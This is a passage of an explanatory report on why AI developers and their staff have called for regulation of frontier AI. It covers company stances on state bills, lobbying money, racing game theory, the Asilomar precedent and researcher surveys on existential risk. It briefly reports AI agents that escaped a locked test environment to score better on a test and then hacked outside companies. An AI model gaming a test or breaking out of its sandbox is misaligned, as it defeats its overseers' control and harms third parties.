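The first two rows are roughly comparable, but the others are not. The Google figure is the number of signatories from anywhere in Google divided by the staff of its AI lab alone. The share falls to 0.1% when calculated against all of the approximately 190,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Most of Meta's 79,000 employees work on its social networks and advertising business. Far fewer work on its frontier models, so the share among those people is probably well above 0.1%.

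These percentages are the share of staff who signed the statement, not the share who agree with it. Before signing, someone has to hear about the statement, agree with it and decide that signing is worth the trouble and the risk, so the share who sign is the product of those three proportions. OpenAI's 3.2% on the first day fits equally well with very different levels of agreement. If half of the staff had heard of the statement and a tenth of those who heard of it and agreed went on to sign, then 63% of staff agreed. If everyone had heard of it and half of those who agreed signed, only about 6% agreed.

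For the same reason, Anthropic's share doesn't show that its staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, which probably made staff there feel safe signing and may have made them feel expected to. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people. The signatories also include people who don't build models, such as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta.

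The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, who are the chief scientists or chief science officers of competing AI developers. The list had grown to 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Mowshowitz noted the conspicuous absence of staff from SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

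### Earlier appeals from inside the industry

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". It did not commit them to any particular policy.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a narrower appeal, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were from OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. They asked companies, not governments, to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report dangers to the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who speak publicly when other routes have failed. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold a lab to account while governments lack effective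 oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, whereas much of what worried them was legal.

That September, more than a hundred current and former lab employees urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign Senate Bill 1047, which covered the most expensive AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* drew about ten times as many names, but it made a broad request to prepare and came after two more years of alarming progress and rapid hiring. The letter to Newsom is in one respect stronger evidence of support for regulation, because it backed a specific text with specific duties and penalties, and signatories then working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employers.

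In June 2026 a group of company executives also wrote to Congress about biological weapons, a danger that OpenAI lists among its policy priorities.

### Where companies stood on particular laws

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

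OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules on such risks. Google and Meta also objected. Meta's main argument was that developers who publish their models can't control what others do with them. Anthropic first asked for changes, including a reduction in the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models based on their cost rather than how people used them.

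Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the liability for disasters. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by joining a comparable European code or making a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the law a positive step after the signing.

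New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of it but said they would prefer a federal law. Companies have therefore found it easier to support transparency duties than liability and audits. In interviews, lab researchers showed a similar preference for disclosure over prohibition, so the companies' position may be fairly close to that of many of their staff.

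Federal pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, divided the companies more sharply. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI rules. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that the ban was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban.

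A company can consistently support regulation and oppose separate rules in each of the fifty states, because it sells the same model everywhere and conflicting rules would cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. But Congress had passed no frontier AI law to replace the state laws, and until it did, the ten-year ban would have left companies with fewer binding duties. A company's position on pre-emption is easier to interpret when the company also says which federal duties it would accept.

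| Company | Public statement | Bill supported | Bill opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* | SB 53; RAISE Act | Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*; signed the July 2026 letter on open models | RAISE Act | SB 1047 |
| Google | Signed the letter on open models | None of these | SB 1047 |
| Meta | Signed the letter on open models | None of these; welcomed SB 53 once it was law | SB 1047 |
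| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX, signed the letter on open models | SB 1047, through Musk | None of these |

The table simplifies some positions. It omits Anthropic's qualified approval of SB 1047 because the company did not endorse the bill. Trade associations also lobby for several companies, which lets a firm oppose a bill without doing so under its own name.

By September 2026 state legislators were appealing to the companies in turn. Staff had asked the government to build tools for slowing down development. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called on all the labs to agree on a framework for pacing development without waiting for the government. The sponsors argued that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

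### Money in elections

Political spending commits a donor more than a statement does. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. The network favours a single national framework over state-by-state rules, and it reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

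Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. It put $20 million into one for California in August 2025 and announced another for other states the next month.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. The early sums behind the committees wary of state regulation total well over six times what Anthropic gave this group, which favours such regulation.

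Employees' political donations don't always match their employer's position. When OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, its president, Brockman, was personally a leading donor to Leading the Future, the network campaigning against the law's sponsor. His donations are compatible with OpenAI's statement if he objects only to states writing the rules, but the statement alone gives an incomplete account of where OpenAI's leadership stands.

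### The July 2026 letter on open models

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, companies had sent Washington a letter asking for something close to the opposite. It concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. A new Chinese model of this kind, Kimi K3, had come close to the performance of the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models.

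*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published, had 25 signatories at its launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). By 2 August, Willison counted 235, including OpenAI, which had signed late. The signatories conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't recall a model after releasing it or easily trace altered copies. They argued that prohibition would still be the wrong response, because closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

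Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and that banning American businesses from using them would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

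His proposals would also have constrained some of Anthropic's competitors, and critics accused the company of protecting its business. The letter's signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the smaller firms build products on models they could not afford to train themselves. Whatever the motives, mandatory testing of every powerful model before release would restrict Anthropic's own products more than anything in the companies' letter.

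OpenAI signed the open-models letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a week. The two positions are compatible, since the letter opposed premature restrictions and *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools to use later. But the companies that signed the letter wanted safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas the point of pacing is to act before a harm that might be irreversible. The two approaches would conflict once an open model approached the capability level that had triggered a slowdown. Exempting the model would let anyone keep running and improving it, but many of the companies would regard including it as the kind of restriction they had warned against.

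### Proposals to limit how capable AI becomes

By September, leaders at OpenAI were making more urgent appeals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI also pledged to build industry standards "with or without government support". But The Decoder pointed out that the blog post in which OpenAI called for coordinated slowing when needed also named building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three core goals. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared that this development might get out of control.

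In November, Pachocki proposed a way to measure how fast the frontier is moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this. Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a passage. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

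Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. He published OpenAI's figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. A commenter from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computers more efficiently. Perplexity captures at least some of those gains, which a cap on computing power would miss.

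Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. OpenAI says that in September it had already stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for a time, because an agent had got out of a restricted environment.

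Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, and what would happen to a lab that did not. Unless an outside party could inspect the figures and stop a lab, even strict limits would be a form of self-regulation, much weaker than the government-backed verification that many of the July signatories seem to have had in mind.

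Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that using it as the basis for a limit has three drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Much of a modern model's skill at science and programming comes from this stage. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining, spend its computing power on reinforcement learning, and keep producing more capable models while its measured loss stayed the same.

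## Possible reasons why developers want rules for their own work

Companies rarely ask governments to restrict their own products, so when AI developers do it, people look for an explanation. The explanations range from flattering to unflattering, and several can be true at once. For example, an engineer may sign a statement out of fear while her employer endorses it to stay on good terms with legislators. But each explanation implies different behaviour, some of which is already visible.

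### Seeing the failures first

The explanation most flattering to developers is that they know more, because they test AI systems before release and watch them fail. Some of the failures convince them that their company's safeguards are inadequate, so they want someone outside the company to have a say.

The timing of the recent appeals supports this. Axios connects them to a series of discoveries inside the labs. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped a locked test environment to score better on a test, and had also hacked Modal Labs. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He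 later said labs might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

But the labs published these discoveries, and most Americans already thought the government had done too little about AI. People evidently don't need inside knowledge to want rules. Insiders also don't always see the danger first. In an interview quoted in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), the microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most of the biologists who began joining DNA from different species in the early 1970s had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about preventing infection. Microbiologists, who were used to handling dangerous germs, had to point out the hazard to them.

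A good test would follow employees of one lab over time and check whether those who start reading incident reports become more supportive of regulation than colleagues who don't. Comparing safety staff with everyone else at a single point in time would not be enough, because many safety staff were worried before they joined. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### The racing game

Competition is the usual explanation for why developers who want to slow down because of a danger would need a government to make them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company guaranteed to be first would invest in safety as far as regulators, courts and customers rewarded it. A company with rivals close behind may invest less, even if all the companies would prefer to be more careful.

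A simple game shows how this works. Two firms each choose whether to pace their development or race. Each gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The last column shows the payoff from racing after a government penalty of 2.

| Rival's choice | Firm paces | Firm races, no penalty | Firm races, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival paces | 3 | 4 | 2 |
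| Rival races | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, each firm does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 lowers the payoffs for racing to 2 and −1, so each firm does better by pacing whatever its rival does. Both firms then pace and get 3 instead of 1, and neither pays the penalty. A firm in this position can sincerely ask for the penalty and still race until it takes effect.

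A firm gains 1 by racing in either row, so any penalty above 1 deters racing if the regulator always catches firms that race. If the regulator catches only 40% of them, a penalty of 2 takes away 0.8 on average, which is less than the firm gains by racing. This is why people who want to pace AI talk so much about verification.

Suppose the rival is foreign and the penalty doesn't reach it. The home firm still paces, because the penalty makes racing the worse choice whatever its rival does. The foreign firm races, because it gets 4 by racing alone and only 3 if both firms pace. The home firm ends up with 0, which is less than the 1 it got with no law. So a firm that would welcome an international penalty has good reason to oppose a national one, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort. Export controls on chips might replace the missing penalty if they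 cut the foreign firm's reward for racing alone to below 3.

International enforcement is difficult. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that no global authority can force countries to comply, that developers can copy models and train them in secret, and that nobody may know which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them. It also suggests that fear may make racing more attractive than the payoffs alone would, because leaders may see falling behind as certain and immediate but catastrophe as only possible and distant.

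The result could change if a race might destroy the winner too, a possibility the numbers above leave out. Suppose that any racing, by one firm or both, carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves each firm with a payoff of −20. A lone racer then expects 1.6 (90% of 4, minus 2), which is less than the 3 it would get by pacing alongside its rival. If the rival is already racing, though, joining in is still better (−1.1 compared with −2). Each firm now wants to do whatever the other does, so both need assurance that the other will pace more than they need punishment for racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

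More elaborate models add time and the number of competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed between zero and full at every moment, while safety research advances at its own fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. Firms race in fewer circumstances if they consider any of society's losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two reasons for going too fast: each lab wants to win the prize, and each ignores some of the danger it creates for everyone else. Removing the contest for the prize before addressing the second reason closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. A voluntary accord without penalties doesn't slow the labs in this model at all, because each can still put as much of its computing power into research as it likes. The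 exact percentages depend on assumptions, including that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research.

Critics ask why companies want Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this objection among several and says it has merit. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for its rivals, so a lab can evidently take a short pause on its own, and the game describes a long pause better than a short one.

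If coordination is the real reason, a lab should accept a binding limit and outside inspectors as soon as its competitors do, but if it is an excuse, the lab will keep saying that conditions aren't right. The excuse has become weaker because by September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all spoken in favour of pacing, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Axios reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. The game predicts this behaviour from firms that face no penalty, but a company that only wanted to sound careful would do the same.

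### Rules as protection from competitors

A less charitable explanation is that developers may expect to benefit from the rules. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) challenged the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public, arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

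Stigler thought that an industry might want four things from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitutes, and price controls. Money is often a poor choice because new firms will enter the industry to share it, while a barrier keeps them out. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

His most detailed example is the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't match, and where the roads were good. These three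 factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The result only partly supports Stigler, because heavy trucks damage poor roads and a legislature acting only in the public interest would also consider road quality.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that some companies feared losing rules that cost them money. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists openly lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Politicians could satisfy both groups while talking only about morality.

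Applied to AI, the argument is that safety rules cost a large company roughly the same as a small one, so they hurt the small one more. If a reporting duty cost $10 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Large labs would therefore gain from the duty, and people who sincerely fear AI would be the Baptists.

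Regulation can protect established labs from start-ups only if it applies to the start-ups. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind large developers, so the established labs bear compliance costs that small entrants avoid. Keeping start-ups out is therefore an unlikely reason for Anthropic to have supported SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which also covered only the most expensive models, as companies normally oppose costs that fall on them. Stigler's theory can accommodate an exemption for small firms, because he thought they had more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. But while the theory explains how small firms get favourable treatment, it doesn't explain why a large firm would ask for such a law.

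Subtler versions of the commercial explanation remain plausible. A start-up that expects to grow will eventually cross the threshold, and Stigler expected regulation to slow the growth of new firms as well as their entry. A lab that already publishes safety plans also has less to lose from compulsory publication than a rival that doesn't. The theory fits some demands much better than others. Stigler cited butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine, a substitute for their product. Free open-weight models are a substitute for Anthropic's paid ones, and the action against distillation that the company wants would make it harder for competitors to build on its work. That action may be justified, but Anthropic would profit from it in a way that it doesn't from SB 53.

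The theory is also easy to overuse. According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, overclaiming is perhaps the most notable weakness of Stigler's article. If support for a rule counts as proof that a company gains from it, and opposition as proof that the company wants to avoid costs, nothing a company does could be evidence against the theory. A fairer test is whether a lab keeps supporting a bill after legislators exempt its small competitors, and whether it ever supports a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

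### Asilomar and the fear of harsher rules

People who expect regulation may prefer to write it themselves. If a mild rule adopted early satisfies the public, legislators will feel less pressure to pass a strict one later. The best-documented case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the story to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, after the technique had become much easier, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of work. In February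 1975, about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the research could resume.

Several participants worried that the government would regulate their work. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), a critical essay on a website that campaigns against genetic engineering, reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, described the coming meeting in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Briggle's *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Berg's warning that recommendations that looked self-serving would risk "having standards imposed". On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that courts could hold them liable for accidents and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

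The next morning they agreed, with four or five voting against, to match the strictness of laboratory precautions to the risk of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules a day later. The NIH had no legal power to regulate, which suited scientists who wanted "guidelines, not regulations", as Peterson puts it. But it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out.

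Legislators tried to go further. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill for a national commission like those that regulated atomic energy, but the bill died in a House committee. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists, including Zinder, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium.

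Asilomar can't have been only a successful attempt to head off legislation. Pollack and Berg were worried in 1971, before there was any public pressure. When the NIH committee drafted looser rules in 1975, Berg and other scientists protested, and 48 biologists signed a joint letter against the draft. People who only wanted to keep the government away might have welcomed the draft, although they might also have feared that lax rules would provoke Congress. By speaking out, the scientists also helped to create the threat of legislation that they feared. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, insist that the primary motive was to protect people and the environment, while noting with satisfaction that "restrictive national legislation was avoided".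 They had helped to organise the conference and so were not neutral, but the sequence of events supports them. Concern about safety seems to have started the process, and fear of legislation then influenced who wrote the rules and what form they took.

Asilomar also illustrates the problem of foreign rivals. Before the meeting closed, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to develop biological weapons for their government in return for more funding, and hid this from the other participants.

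The wish to head off harsher rules is consistent with AI companies being more comfortable with SB 53 than with SB 1047. It fits *Pacing the Frontier* poorly, because the 2026 signatories asked the government to acquire the means to slow them down, whereas scientists at Asilomar wanted to keep power away from the government. Companies with this motive should also lose interest in mild rules once the threat of harsher ones recedes. One test would be whether the labs still wanted any rules after a year in which Congress and the states stopped proposing strict bills.

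### Legal certainty and shared blame

A company may prefer a strict published rule to a lenient one that it has to guess. Suppose complying with a published standard would cost a lab $20 million a year. Without the standard, there is a 5% chance each year that officials block a product worth $1 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. If the standard removed that risk, the lab would gain by asking for it even if it thought the standard did nothing for safety. Blocked products were a realistic concern in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration was restricting new models case by case.

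The same reasoning explains why companies care so much about having one set of rules. In the 1970s, according to Xconomy, biologists and investors feared that a patchwork of regulation would cripple American biotechnology. AI companies now say much the same about state laws. But a desire for certainty alone can't explain a preference for strict rules, since a clear and permissive rule would be cheaper to follow. A company that wants only certainty should accept almost any uniform standard.

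Developers may also want the state to share the blame. If a regulator approves a model that later causes harm, the company can point to the approval. In the United States, this would offer limited protection, because obeying a safety law usually doesn't defeat a negligence claim by itself. Developers who wanted to share the blame would also probably favor licensing, in which an official decides whether a model can be released. The labs have mostly preferred transparency duties, which leave that decision, and much of the responsibility, with them. An offer by a lab to accept rules only in exchange for immunity from lawsuits would be stronger evidence of blame-shifting.

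### Reputation and recruitment

Support for regulation may also be a form of advertising. Customers and officials like to deal with companies that seem responsible, and some researchers choose employers partly for the company's attitude to safety. A public statement is easy to make, so a company might make one whatever its leaders believe.

The weakness of this explanation is that any lab can easily say it favours regulation, so saying so doesn't distinguish one lab from another, and the audience learns to discount it. The public already seems to, judging by how few of Verasight's respondents believed the companies' proposals were sincere. Researchers may be easier to impress than the public, and a lab that lost a few of its best scientists to a safer-looking rival would certainly notice. But researchers also see more of what the company does, so they are harder to fool.

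Expensive or unpublicised acts help to distinguish conviction from advertising. A company that delays a profitable model without publicising the delay gains no reputation from it. Similarly, nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* stayed anonymous, so they gained no reputation from signing.

### What applies to staff and what applies only to firms

Most of the commercial explanations concern firms. An engineer doesn't negotiate with fifty state governments, and anyone who sued would usually sue her employer. She may own shares, but most employees own too few to gain much from a favorable rule. If a rule that excluded competitors raised a lab's value by $1 billion, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would gain $10,000. If the rule slowed the lab down instead, she might lose considerably more. Founders and senior executives own far larger stakes, so Stigler's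 theory applies to them almost as well as to the company.

Knowledge and coordination better explain why ordinary staff want rules. An employee who thinks her lab is moving too fast faces a smaller version of the racing game. If she resigns, the lab will probably replace her and continue at the same speed, so she gives up her job and changes almost nothing. A rule that slowed every lab would let her keep her job and get the result she wants. Some signatories described the situation this way. Axios reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race.

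Reputation can influence staff too, since people like to agree with colleagues they admire, especially when the chief executive has already signed. Staff appeals are also not always independent of the company. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, so the statement is weaker evidence of what employees would have asked for on their own.

### Why motive does not settle merit

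Proof that a lab supported a safety law only to hurt its competitors would be a reason to distrust the lab, but it would not show that the law was bad. Whether a law is good depends on its effects on everyone. Closing bars on Sundays could have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers profited from it.

The economist Sam Peltzman makes a similar point about Stigler's theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that require companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective are expensive to follow, and large drug companies can afford this more easily than small ones. The rules may still do more good than harm. Something similar could be true of AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs raises the total risk in the cases the model was fitted to, so a barrier to new entrants could make everyone safer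 even if it also enriched the established labs. The barrier could also raise prices and concentrate power, which the model doesn't measure.

Good motives don't guarantee good rules either. The scientists at Asilomar mostly seem to have been sincere, but the early restrictions on recombinant DNA were stricter than the danger turned out to require. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, Berg and Singer could find no documented harm to public health from the technique, though nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 1975.

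The racing game has the same limitation. It shows why two firms would want a penalty, but it includes only the firms' payoffs. Two companies tempted to undercut each other's prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty for price cuts would make both richer at their customers' expense. Stigler listed price-fixing among the favours that industries seek from the state for this reason. A slowdown in AI differs from a price cartel only if slower development protects people outside the labs. That depends on how dangerous the technology is and how well the extra time would be used, and neither can be inferred from both firms wanting the rule.

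Motives still matter when outsiders have to take a developer's word for something. If a lab says that unpublished tests justify a ban on a rival's type of model, its commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the tests. Motives also suggest which parts of a proposal to read most carefully. A company that wants protection from competitors is unlikely to say so openly, but it may well care about the threshold at which the duties begin, the exemptions, and who can carry out the audits.

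## Why AI researchers disagree with one another about risk

A slowdown protects people outside the labs only if AI is dangerous, and AI researchers disagree about how dangerous it is. Their estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, cover almost the whole possible range. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the figure at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero. The typical researcher's view is harder to determine because the two largest surveys seem to contradict each other.

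### Two surveys that seem to conflict

In 2023, half of the 2,778 AI researchers who answered a survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Headlines presented the 5% figure as a warning from the field. But Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

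Both results can be true. The best evidence is how Grace and colleagues' respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. If asked for their single greatest worry, most of these respondents would probably also have named something other than extinction.

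The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. After finding topic-modelling software unhelpful, they read 3,718 written answers by hand and gave each up to three of about fifty labels. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. "Existential risk" covered 3.4% of answers, and a separate label, "alignment and control", covered 4.0%. Together they could cover at most 7.4%, which would make them the fourth most common worry, just ahead of jobs. Adding the labels for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment raises the maximum to 12%, though the true total is probably lower because some answers had more than one of these labels.

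The two surveys are still somewhat hard to reconcile. One in ten of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If the UCL respondents held similar views, and only people that pessimistic named existential risk, then about two thirds of the most pessimistic researchers named something else. It's hard to see why someone who saw a one-in-four chance of extinction would worry more about fake videos. The broader 12% count removes the discrepancy, but only by including some very vague answers. The samples also differed, since the UCL team's list included social scientists who study AI and engineers who only apply it. Some researchers may also give a probability in a survey without believing it firmly enough to worry about it.

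### What a 5% answer means

Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Their 2024 preprint reports these results:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

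Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them combined. Yet respondents asked the more specific question gave higher estimates, as in 2022, and the difference is larger than chance would easily produce. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. The means are also about two to three times the medians, because a minority gave very high estimates.

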